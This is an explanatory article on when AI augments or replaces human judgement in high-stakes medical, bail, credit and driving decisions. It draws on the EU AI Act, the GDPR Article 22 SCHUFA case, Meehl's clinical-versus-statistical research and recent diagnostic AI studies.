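# Augmenting or replacing human judgement with AI in high-stakes decisions, and how the purposes of AI systems are specified

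## What a high-stakes decision is and how AI enters it

Hospitals, courts, police forces and carmakers use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can cause a person to lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood. AI augments human judgement when it informs or advises a person who still makes the decision. It replaces that judgement when its output settles the decision, whether or not a person is formally present. The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act covers both uses. *Article 3* describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The same program, with no change to its code, can advise staff in one hospital and make the decision in another.

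### What makes the stakes high

A high-stakes decision is one where an error can seriously, and often irreversibly, harm someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. A doctor on a children's ward makes one when choosing whether to start antibiotics for a child who may have sepsis, a condition in which the body injures itself in response to an infection. A judge makes one when deciding whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. A driver makes one when a shape appears at the edge of the road and there is about a second to brake.

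All three decisions can do grave harm, but they differ in how much of it can be undone. The doctor can stop the antibiotics if the laboratory finds no infection, but nobody can reverse organ failure in a child who went untreated. The judge can release a defendant at a later hearing, but the defendant will already have spent weeks in jail and may have lost a job. The driver has no later chance to change the decision.

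These decisions also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. The doctor's mistakes harm the patient. The judge's harm the defendant if the detention was unnecessary, or a stranger if the release was unwise. Only the driver shares the danger with the others affected, who include passengers and pedestrians who never agreed to it.

Lawmakers use much the same tests. Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to weigh several criteria before it adds a use of AI to the Act's "high-risk" list, including the intensity of the harm, the number of people it could reach, whether those people can realistically opt out, and how much power the organisation using the system holds over them. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome can be reversed, and an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Under that rule, a wrongful night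 in jail is not easily reversible, even if a judge releases the person the next morning.

The US federal government uses the term "high-impact" for a similar idea. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify with or without human oversight.

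The EU definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the stakes of a decision are the severity half. A second doctor who checks every prescription makes an error less likely, but an error that gets through could harm the patient just as badly. Article 7 mixes severity with probability, since the Commission must also consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. This is reasonable for a regulator ranking systems, but less so for anyone asking how serious a decision is. The answer affects how a decision should be overseen, because the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises organisations to match oversight to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where people's rights and freedoms are in serious danger and lighter ones elsewhere.

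### The steps of a decision

Most decisions have five steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, acting and reviewing the result. The doctor examines the child and orders blood tests, works out what the signs mean, chooses a treatment, prescribes it, and reviews the case when the test results come back. A judge takes the same steps over a hearing and the weeks after it. A driver takes the first four in a second or two, and an insurer, the police or the carmaker reviews the result later.

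AI can do any of these steps while people do the rest, and engineers rate how much it does on scales called levels of automation. But the early steps shape the later ones. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) points out that a system that only makes a suggestion has already determined which data matter and drawn inferences from them before anyone sees the result.

One of its examples is similar to a bail decision. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that classified suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Formally, the tool only did the analysis and officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

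### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish prediction from judgement. Prediction uses available information to generate missing information, which is roughly information about what will happen. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation that might arise, which guides the choice of what to do.

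In their notation, a decision maker picks an action *x* from a set *X*. The payoff *u*(*x*, θ) depends on the action and on θ, the true state of the world, which the decision maker does not know. A prediction provides a signal *s*, and the signal turns prior beliefs about θ into updated beliefs *F*(θ | *s*). The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

max over *x* in *X* of ∫ *u*(*x*, θ) d*F*(θ | *s*)

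In Agrawal and colleagues' model, someone has to spend time and effort discovering *u*, which textbook decision theory takes as given. Better prediction makes *F* more precise but does not change *u*.

Their plainest example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. Because it doesn't know, it must also determine how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. In radiology, software might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. Somebody still has to decide what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case.

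In theory, better prediction makes human judgement more valuable in some cases but not all. In the 2019 model, the two complement each other as long as judgement is not too difficult. In a companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that better prediction raises the return to some types of judgement and lowers it for others. They also showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the result. These findings come from theoretical models, not from observations of doctors or judges.

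The model also rests on the assumption that only people can exercise judgement. The justification in 2019 was that an AI could not work out what people value, except in rudimentary experiments in closed settings. That justification is weaker now that a general-purpose language model will, when asked, assign weights to the outcomes as readily as it estimates their chances. But the weights may be wrong, and the patient, or the public in a bail case, may never have accepted them.

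One difficulty with prediction is choosing what to predict. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. Doctors treat the course of an illness, but many medical models classify a patient's state at a single moment because the data make that easy.

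### False positives and false negatives

A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a false alarm, as when a system flags sepsis in a child who does not have it, rates a defendant as dangerous who would have harmed nobody, or brakes for a plastic bag and risks a collision from behind. A false negative is a miss, as when a system fails to flag sepsis in a child who then deteriorates untreated, rates a defendant as safe who hurts someone after release, or fails to brake for a pedestrian and hits them.

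Which error is worse is a matter of judgement, and the answer fixes how sure one must be before acting. Suppose that needless antibiotics do harm *a*, that a missed case of sepsis does harm *b*, and that correct choices cost nothing. With a probability *p* of sepsis, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and waiting has an expected cost of *pb*. Treating is better whenever

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

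A doctor who thinks missing a case is 19 times as bad as treating a patient unnecessarily should treat when the probability of disease is above 5 percent, while a doctor who thinks it is four times as bad should treat only above 20 percent. At a predicted probability of 10 percent, the first doctor would treat and the second would not, and neither would be mistaken about the facts. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but causes more false alarms, and reducing both missed cases and false alarms requires better predictions.

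When a condition is rare, even a system that detects most cases can produce mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 children on a ward have sepsis, a system that catches 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other children will flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so fewer than one alarm in six is genuine. It is reasonable for a nurse to learn to distrust such alarms, but a nurse who does will eventually dismiss a real one.

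Counting errors also requires knowing the correct answer, and often no one can be sure of it. The current criteria for sepsis in children require a suspected infection. In practice, Sokol and colleagues explain, this means that a physician has ordered a microbiological test, and physicians order too many of them. The likely result is overdiagnosis and too many antibiotics, and a model trained on those records learns to reproduce both. The correct answer is even harder to know in bail decisions, because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what that defendant would have done if released.

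### Who is involved

At least five parties take part in such a decision or have an interest in it. The provider develops the AI system, puts it on the market and states its intended purpose, which is the use it is meant for. The deployer, such as a hospital, court service or taxi company, uses the system in its own work. The operator is the individual who works with the system, such as a doctor, judge or driver. The affected person lives with the result. The regulator sets or enforces rules for the others.

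The EU AI Act defines most of these roles, but two of its terms can mislead. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and other businesses, rather than the person at the controls. "Deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a taxi company is a deployer but a private motorist using the same software is not. One organisation can hold two roles, as when a company both builds a driverless car and runs the taxi service.

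The provider, the operator and the person affected by a decision each know different things about it. The provider knows how it built and tested the system but seldom sees the ward or courtroom where it is used. The operator sees the case but may know little about the software. The affected person knows the most about their circumstances and, as the EDPS notes, may not know that an automated system is involved.

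### In the loop and on the loop

A human can supervise an automated system in two standard ways. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each output takes effect. For example, the sepsis alert does not change treatment until the doctor writes the prescription. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a driver monitors a car that steers and brakes itself.

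Whether AI advises a human or acts in their place often depends on how quickly the decision must be made. A judge can spend an hour considering a recommendation, so a court can keep a human in the loop, but emergency braking leaves no time for human approval. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that requiring prior approval would be impracticable when an AI safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm. The agency using the mechanism must still determine who oversees it and who is accountable for it.

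A judge who signs every recommendation unread is still in the loop, so you can't tell from either label whose judgement decides the case. According to the US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result, but human oversight alone does not meet this standard.

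### From Fitts's list to general-purpose models

People have used explicit principles to divide work between themselves and machines for at least 75 years. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US agency planning the future of air traffic control. It lists people as better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part years later, reasoning from particulars to general principles, and exercising judgement. It lists machines as better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

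Fitts's list came with a warning that later writers remember less well than the list itself. One of the four arrangements Fitts considered was automatic control with a human monitor, an older name for supervision on the loop. He and his co-authors thought it among the worst jobs to give a person who has to stay alert, because people with little to do grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. They proposed that machines monitor people instead. They also cited an experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented, then suddenly shown their instruments and had to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls, in which time a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres.

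Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a closer partnership between people and computers. Licklider, an American psychologist who turned to computing, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs, though he admitted that this was a sample of one. He proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers do the routine work in between, quickly enough for people to think with them. People would also handle the rare situations for which the computer had no procedure. Much of this division of work anticipates the distinction between prediction and judgement, but Licklider did not expect it to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most of its functions eventually,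 and guessed that the partnership might be useful for 15 years, though it could be 10 or 500.

Fitts also cautioned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build, and parts of the list are now out of date. In 1951 it assigned drawing general patterns from examples to humans, but machine learning now does this. The larger change is in flexibility. Fitts observed that a machine has only as much flexibility as its designer built in, so its capabilities were a fair guide to its job. General-purpose models, however, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. People now use these models in medicine, legal work and the development of driving systems, but the models' capabilities are a very poor guide to what a hospital, court or carmaker should rely on them to do.

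This raises two questions. The first is whether a person or an AI system should make decisions in which an error could deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood. The second is who defines the system's job, whatever its part in the decision, and how anyone can check that it does that job as defined.

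## The line between augmenting and replacing a decision maker

AI replaces a person's judgement when the decision follows the system's output regardless of what else the person knows or thinks about the case. It augments that judgement if, given the same output, a difference in what else the person knew or thought would have changed the decision. For example, a doctor who starts antibiotics despite a low sepsis score, because the child's skin is cold and mottled, is acting on information other than the score.

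"A human makes the final decision" means only that a person acts last, and that person can copy *a* every time. The custody officers in Durham acted last and still frequently followed the risk tool. The phrase is unclear partly because "making the decision" can mean either judging or authorising. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates prediction and evaluation, which is scoring a case against some criterion, from judgement and authorisation. Judgement determines which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation commits the organisation to act, and a person can give it by signing without having judged anything.

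According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, German lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary on EU data protection law, a decision counts as only partly automated if someone has the power to review the machine's result on its merits and change it, and uses that power. Someone with no authority over the result doesn't meet this test, and neither does the engineer who trained the model.

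### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Engineers once described automation with a single scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores people. The levels between include computers that suggest one option, act if a person approves, or give the person a limited time to veto. Software that reads every scan on a ward but makes no decisions is hard to place on a single scale.

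Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The scheme was meant to give them an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of it.

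A hypothetical sepsis system on a children's ward shows how the scheme works.

| Function | This system | The same function with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Copies heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results from the patient record; nurses enter the rest | Orders its own blood tests when a result is missing |
| Information analysis | Calculates the probability of sepsis | Also rules out other explanations for the same signs |
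| Decision selection | Suggests one antibiotic and a dose | Selects the treatment and gives the doctor ten minutes to veto it |
| Action | None: the doctor prescribes and a nurse gives the drug | Sends the order to an infusion pump, which starts the dose |

This system highly automates acquisition and analysis, moderately automates decision selection, and does not automate action. The hospital could later connect the pump to the system without changing the prediction, and the child would then be treated without waiting for a doctor.

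The scheme describes the machine well, but two wards with identical systems can still differ in who decides. The doctor on one ward examines each child before opening the suggestion, while the doctor on the other covers three wards at night and approves suggestions from a phone. Automating the early functions can also influence the decision more than it seems to. If the software has no field for a parent's remark that the child is unusually drowsy, and the doctor works only from the screen, the remark cannot affect the treatment.

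Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels. Critics objected that a single scale applies only when more automation means less human control. Car engineers and aviation regulators have since drawn up their own scales.

### Three tests

Finding out whose judgement settles a decision requires looking at the person as well as the machine. Three tests help, and each has a weakness that the others partly make up for.

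To tell whether a system augments or replaces a decision maker, we can first ask whether the outcome would have differed had the person judged alone. If it would have been the same in case after case, the system has changed nothing. If it would have differed, the output had an effect, but so does good advice. A doctor who is about to send a child home, reads the system's warning, examines the child again and finds a weak pulse has learned something and used it. We should therefore also ask whether the treatment would have changed if the system had given the opposite output for the same child. If reversing the output would nearly always change the treatment, however clear the other signs were, the output settles the decision.

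A hospital can estimate the answer to the original question by having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the output. It can test the reverse question only in simulations, because nobody should add false alerts to real children's care. Override rates, the share of outputs that people reject, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A doctor who follows 99 percent of suggestions may be accepting them unchecked, or may be checking each one in a system that is right 99 percent of the time.

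To exercise their own judgement, a decision maker needs **information beyond the AI's output**. Someone who sees only a score has no grounds for departing from it in one case and not in another. The information must bear on the case, and the person needs enough time and skill to use it. A second AI's opinion may add less than it seems to. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models judged the same material but supplied only about two independent votes' worth of information, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Later checks also cannot restore information that an earlier summary left out.

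The one exception is when the person knows what the possible outcomes are worth to them. A patient who learns that an operation carries a 10 percent risk may have no other medical facts and still make a real decision by weighing those outcomes. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the machine supplies the prediction and the patient supplies the judgement. This works when the machine gives a probability, but much less well when it gives a recommendation, which already includes someone's valuation of the outcomes.

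Whether a system augments or replaces a decision maker depends partly on whether the person can override its output without too much burden. Suppose a loan officer who lends against a bad score has to write a justification and answer for any default, while one who refuses the loan writes nothing, and nobody learns whether the rejected customer would have repaid. The officer is formally allowed to disagree with the score, but the bank discourages disagreement only when it favours lending. Some burden is reasonable, since having to give a reason discourages careless overrides. The burden is too great when a conscientious person who thinks the output is wrong would still follow it. Hill draws here on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens.

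Except in cases like the patient's, a person has been replaced if they have only the system's output to go on or cannot realistically refuse it. A manager can check for both conditions before the system goes live. When a person has other information and can refuse the output, only the difference test can show whether they use that freedom, and the test needs records of many decisions.

### Hard cases

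When a triage tool removes cases before anyone sees them, those cases have no human decision maker to test. In the earlier example of 1,000 children, the system flagged 116 and passed over 884, two of whom had sepsis. If the hospital tells staff to investigate only flagged children, the system augments the doctors' judgement for the 116 and replaces it for the 884. Override rates would not reveal this, since doctors can override only what they see. Hill therefore treats a confidence threshold as a way of allocating practical decision rights, which can shift without any change to the organisation chart. Helbing classes the ranking of job applicants as mere decision support, outside the legal ban on automated decisions. That is fair if a recruiter reads the whole list, but if the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 600 applications, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 580.

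A preselected default is harder to classify, because refusing it takes one click. Much depends on what happens if the doctor does nothing. If a form arrives with an antibiotic already ticked but takes effect only when the doctor signs it, the doctor is in the loop and may well have examined the child. If the order goes through unless somebody cancels it, the system's output can determine the treatment just because nobody was paying attention. Both versions can pass the information and refusal tests but fail the difference test. To check, a hospital could vary which of two equally suitable antibiotics comes ticked and see whether prescriptions change with it.

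When an AI drafts the reasons as well as the recommendation, the written reasons no longer show that an official thought about the case. Courts and auditors have long relied on that evidence. If an official writes out why a family lost its benefits, the text is some evidence that the official considered the family's situation, but an AI's draft can read the same whether or not anybody read the file. The AI also chooses which facts to include, so an official who reads only the draft fails the information test even if the full file is easy to open. Sokol and colleagues make a similar complaint about medical software. They call "decision support" a misnomer for most of it, because it gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement, and the support it does offer is mostly justification for the prediction. A simple safeguard is to have the official record a provisional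 view, with one reason taken from the file, before seeing the draft. It is not yet clear whether this improves decisions, and Hill proposes experiments that compare people's judgements before and after they see a machine's assessment.

The last hard case is a bank that nearly always follows a credit score, even though it knows the applicant's income and debts and is free to lend to anyone. The bank therefore passes the information and refusal tests. The European Union's highest court has ruled on this arrangement.

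### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

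SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did. In July 2018 a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she had no record of missed payments and had kept up with a mortgage.

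OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score and asked it to erase data she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions. After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

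The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) applies Article 22's three conditions to credit scoring. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. On this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already an automated decision, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies.

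The Court's main worry was that companies could evade the rules by splitting a decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The bank exercised judgement when it chose to rely on SCHUFA's scores, and it may have judged well, but that was a judgement about scoring in general. Article 22 protects individual applicants, and nobody had to weigh OQ's mortgage record against her score. The Court's reasoning comes close to the difference test, because it looked at what happened to applicants with low scores, and not at what bank staff knew or had the power to do.

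### The courts and legislatures since 2023

The Court had accepted the finding about "almost all cases" without saying how to prove it, and German courts soon disagreed with one another about the proof required. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split. In 2025 the Bayreuth Regional Court presumed that the score was decisive because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market, and required SCHUFA to prove otherwise. SCHUFA failed to do so, and the court awarded the claimant 3,000 euros. The Bamberg court awarded 1,000 euros after reading letters from banks. The Leipzig court required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments. The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg, however, required specific proof that the score had determined the refusal in question, partly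 because lending rules require banks to consider income and assets as well.

The higher courts are right that a rule about individual decisions requires evidence about those decisions. But the bank and SCHUFA hold that evidence, and a rejected applicant can rarely show what the bank would have done with a different score. A rebuttable presumption against SCHUFA puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records.

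OQ's own case ended in late 2025. TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many, but the bank requested a score for every application and used a scoring model built specially for that type of loan. PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden court found this reliance enough for Article 22 to apply, whatever else had influenced the outcome. SCHUFA could keep its formulas secret, but the court ordered the Hesse commissioner to make it explain which of OQ's data had produced her score, ranked by influence, and how changes in the data would alter the score.

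Germany has used the exception for decisions that a law authorises. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the German parliament's legal affairs committee, contains the text of section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. Since 20 November 2026, this section has allowed companies to produce and use such scores, but they may not score children or use a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank account transactions. On request, they must disclose the data and criteria they used, the weights that mattered most, and who received the score. Anyone affected by a resulting decision can contest it and demand one from a natural person, though this will help little if that person sees only the score.

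The EU may change Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

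### The automation-augmentation paradox

The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski argued in 2021 that organisations cannot neatly separate augmentation from automation, their word for replacement, because each leads to the other over time. They called this tension the automation-augmentation paradox. In a hospital, for example, doctors might start by correcting the mistakes of a system that predicts sepsis. Their corrections become training data that improves the system, and the hospital lets it handle routine cases alone. Then a new drug or a different mix of patients makes its predictions worse. The hospital now needs doctors who can work out why, but it may no longer have them if it has relied on automation for too long.

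Hill reads the paradox as a warning against treating substitution and complementarity as mutually exclusive, and adds that cheap machine evaluation can create work for people as well as remove it. Suppose a bank's staff check 1,000 of 10,000 payments by hand. If software screens all 10,000 and refers 15 percent to staff, they check 1,500. The software has taken over the screening, but people make more judgements than before. Hill presents this as a deduction, not an observed result, and a referral rate below 10 percent would reverse the increase.

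The paradox is convincing as a claim about organisations over months and years, but it does not tell us whether a single decision was augmented or automated. When TeamBank turned down OQ in July 2018, either someone at the bank could and would have departed from the score because of her mortgage record, or the score determined the outcome. She was entitled to know which, and an account of how the bank's lending methods change over time would not have told her. The parents of a child who went untreated need the same kind of answer.

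Whether a system augments or replaces a decision maker can change even if the software doesn't. This can happen when staff get used to the system, a manager raises a threshold, or a night shift loses a doctor. A hospital may buy a sepsis system in January to advise its doctors and find by December that they no longer examine a child before approving the system's suggestion.

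## The argument from accuracy for letting AI decide

The main argument for letting an AI system settle a decision, instead of having a person approve its suggestions, is that the system makes fewer mistakes. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The decision has a right answer that someone can measure.
2. The AI reaches that answer more often than people do.
3. The test that showed this resembles real use.
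4. Fewer errors mean less harm.

The argument concludes that the AI should decide. This conclusion depends on all four premises, but headlines about a machine beating doctors are usually based on evidence for only the second.

### Right answers and their stand-ins

Some predictions can later be checked against a right answer. A biopsy shows whether a lump was malignant, and court records show whether a released defendant came back. Other decisions, such as which parent a child will live with, have no such answer. The judge can't see how the child would have fared with the other parent, and the parents may disagree about what a good childhood would be.

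Most high-stakes decisions require both a prediction and a judgement of what each outcome is worth, and a test can score only the prediction. So evidence that an AI system is accurate may justify letting it make the prediction without justifying letting it make the decision.

A model can even be trained to predict the wrong thing. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested, and arrests depend on police activity as well as on the offence. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 people with a criminal record, and that 200 in each district commit another crime. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest half of those 200, but only a quarter in the second. The records now show 100 repeat offenders in the first district and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, although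 people in both districts reoffend at the same rate. The model will still look accurate if the developer checks it against later arrests.

One remedy is to train on convictions. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) does this because a conviction requires a court to find guilt, so people the police wrongly arrested do not count as repeat offenders. The paper accepts that its data will miss undetected crimes and crimes that did not end in a conviction. This deals with wrongful arrests but not with the two districts, since a court cannot convict someone the police never caught.

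Defenders of the argument can reply that judges also learn about reoffending from arrests, and that a model's target is at least written down where critics can object to it. Both points are fair, but a judge who knows how heavily the police patrol a district can give less weight to an arrest there. If researchers score the judge and the model against arrests, they will count this adjustment as an error, even though it reflects a better understanding of reoffending.

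### Formulas against clinicians

The claim that machines predict better than people is older than the term "machine learning". In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person, a clinician's informal judgement and a statistical formula. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one selects them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate, according to extracts reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

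One of these studies covered 1,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, were for or against each prisoner. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a parole would succeed, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the count. The psychiatrists could also set aside doubtful cases, which the count did not allow. One of the 21 factors was the nationality of the prisoner's father, so a formula can predict well and still be one that a court should not use.

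Another study in the book suggests that formulas do well because people can recognise relevant features but struggle to combine them reliably. Skilled readers of social work files rated several features of each client's first interview. A crude index built from these ratings predicted the client's later progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47 clients. The same readers' overall predictions were no better than chance, and the readers disagreed with one another.

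Meehl thought it was too early to make a sweeping generalisation from the studies. He knew little about the skill of some of the clinicians, some researchers had tested formulas on the same data they used to build them, and nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis.

Later evidence supported the same conclusion. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 136 studies. Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of them showed the clinician's informal method to be more accurate. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl called the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. But its average advantage in the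 meta-analysis was only about 10 percent, and clinicians often did as well. When the two methods are equally accurate, the case for the mechanical one is that it is cheaper and faster.

The classic objection is that a person may know something decisive that the formula leaves out. The encyclopaedia entry *Paul Meehl* describes Meehl's own example, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician knows that this person has just broken a leg. Meehl's answer was that clinicians rarely have such clear evidence, so they should rarely overrule a valid formula. This is more convincing for a psychologist predicting college grades than for a doctor who can see a child's cold, mottled skin when the software has only the laboratory results.

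The good record of formulas in general is also weak evidence that any one product is accurate. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants using more than 130 undisclosed variables, for over a million people. According to *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms around human psychology, COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

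### Judges and an algorithm in New York

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail, where judges have to make a prediction. State law required judges in New York City to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested there between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, using each person's charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They then simulated a policy in which the algorithm ranked other defendants by risk and the court jailed the riskiest.

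The simulated policy would have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people jailed. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released did not return to court.

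Mullainathan, one of the economists who ran the study, has since described two faults in such decisions. Judges predict risk poorly, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. They are also inconsistent, because different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge's decisions vary from day to day. An algorithm that gives the same answer for the same facts removes the inconsistency even if it predicts no better than a good judge.

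### Step-by-step diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. Most medical AI models receive all the symptoms, test results and scans at once. MAI-DxO has an "orchestrator" that simulates a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, uses the results to revise its hypotheses and orders more tests if needed. The researchers also counted the estimated cost of the tests, so ordering every test was not a good strategy.

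They used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a separate set of more typical emergency cases. The announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and press reports give these results:

| Who made the diagnosis | Hard journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Generalist physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% |

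The gap is large, but its size depends on the comparison group. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that physicians without references scored only 22 percent on the journal cases. Letting doctors use textbooks and internet searches therefore reduced the system's advantage from about 3.7 times to 2.3 times. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had reported an advantage of more than four times in an earlier version of the comparison. 박 also reports TechCrunch's point that the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or to teams.

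The best available doctor might be a fairer comparison for AI, but is hard to identify. As Meehl noted, the best performer in one sample may just have been the luckiest, and a hospital would have to know in advance who the best doctor was. A specialist in the relevant disease is easier to identify. The Microsoft results are strong evidence that AI diagnoses these cases better than a generalist working alone, but they don't show how it compares with the specialists who would normally take over.

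### When the test differs from real use

A fair comparison of AI and human judgement can still mislead if the test leaves out part of the job. In bail cases, the test can't include what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

This can make an algorithm look more accurate than it is. Suppose two defendants have the same charge, age and record. The judge releases one because an employer vouched for him in court, and jails the other because he has talked of leaving the state. Neither fact is in the data. The released man returns to court, so an analyst who sees only the data assumes that the jailed man would have returned too. If the algorithm would have released the jailed man, the analyst counts that as a correct decision, even though he might have fled.

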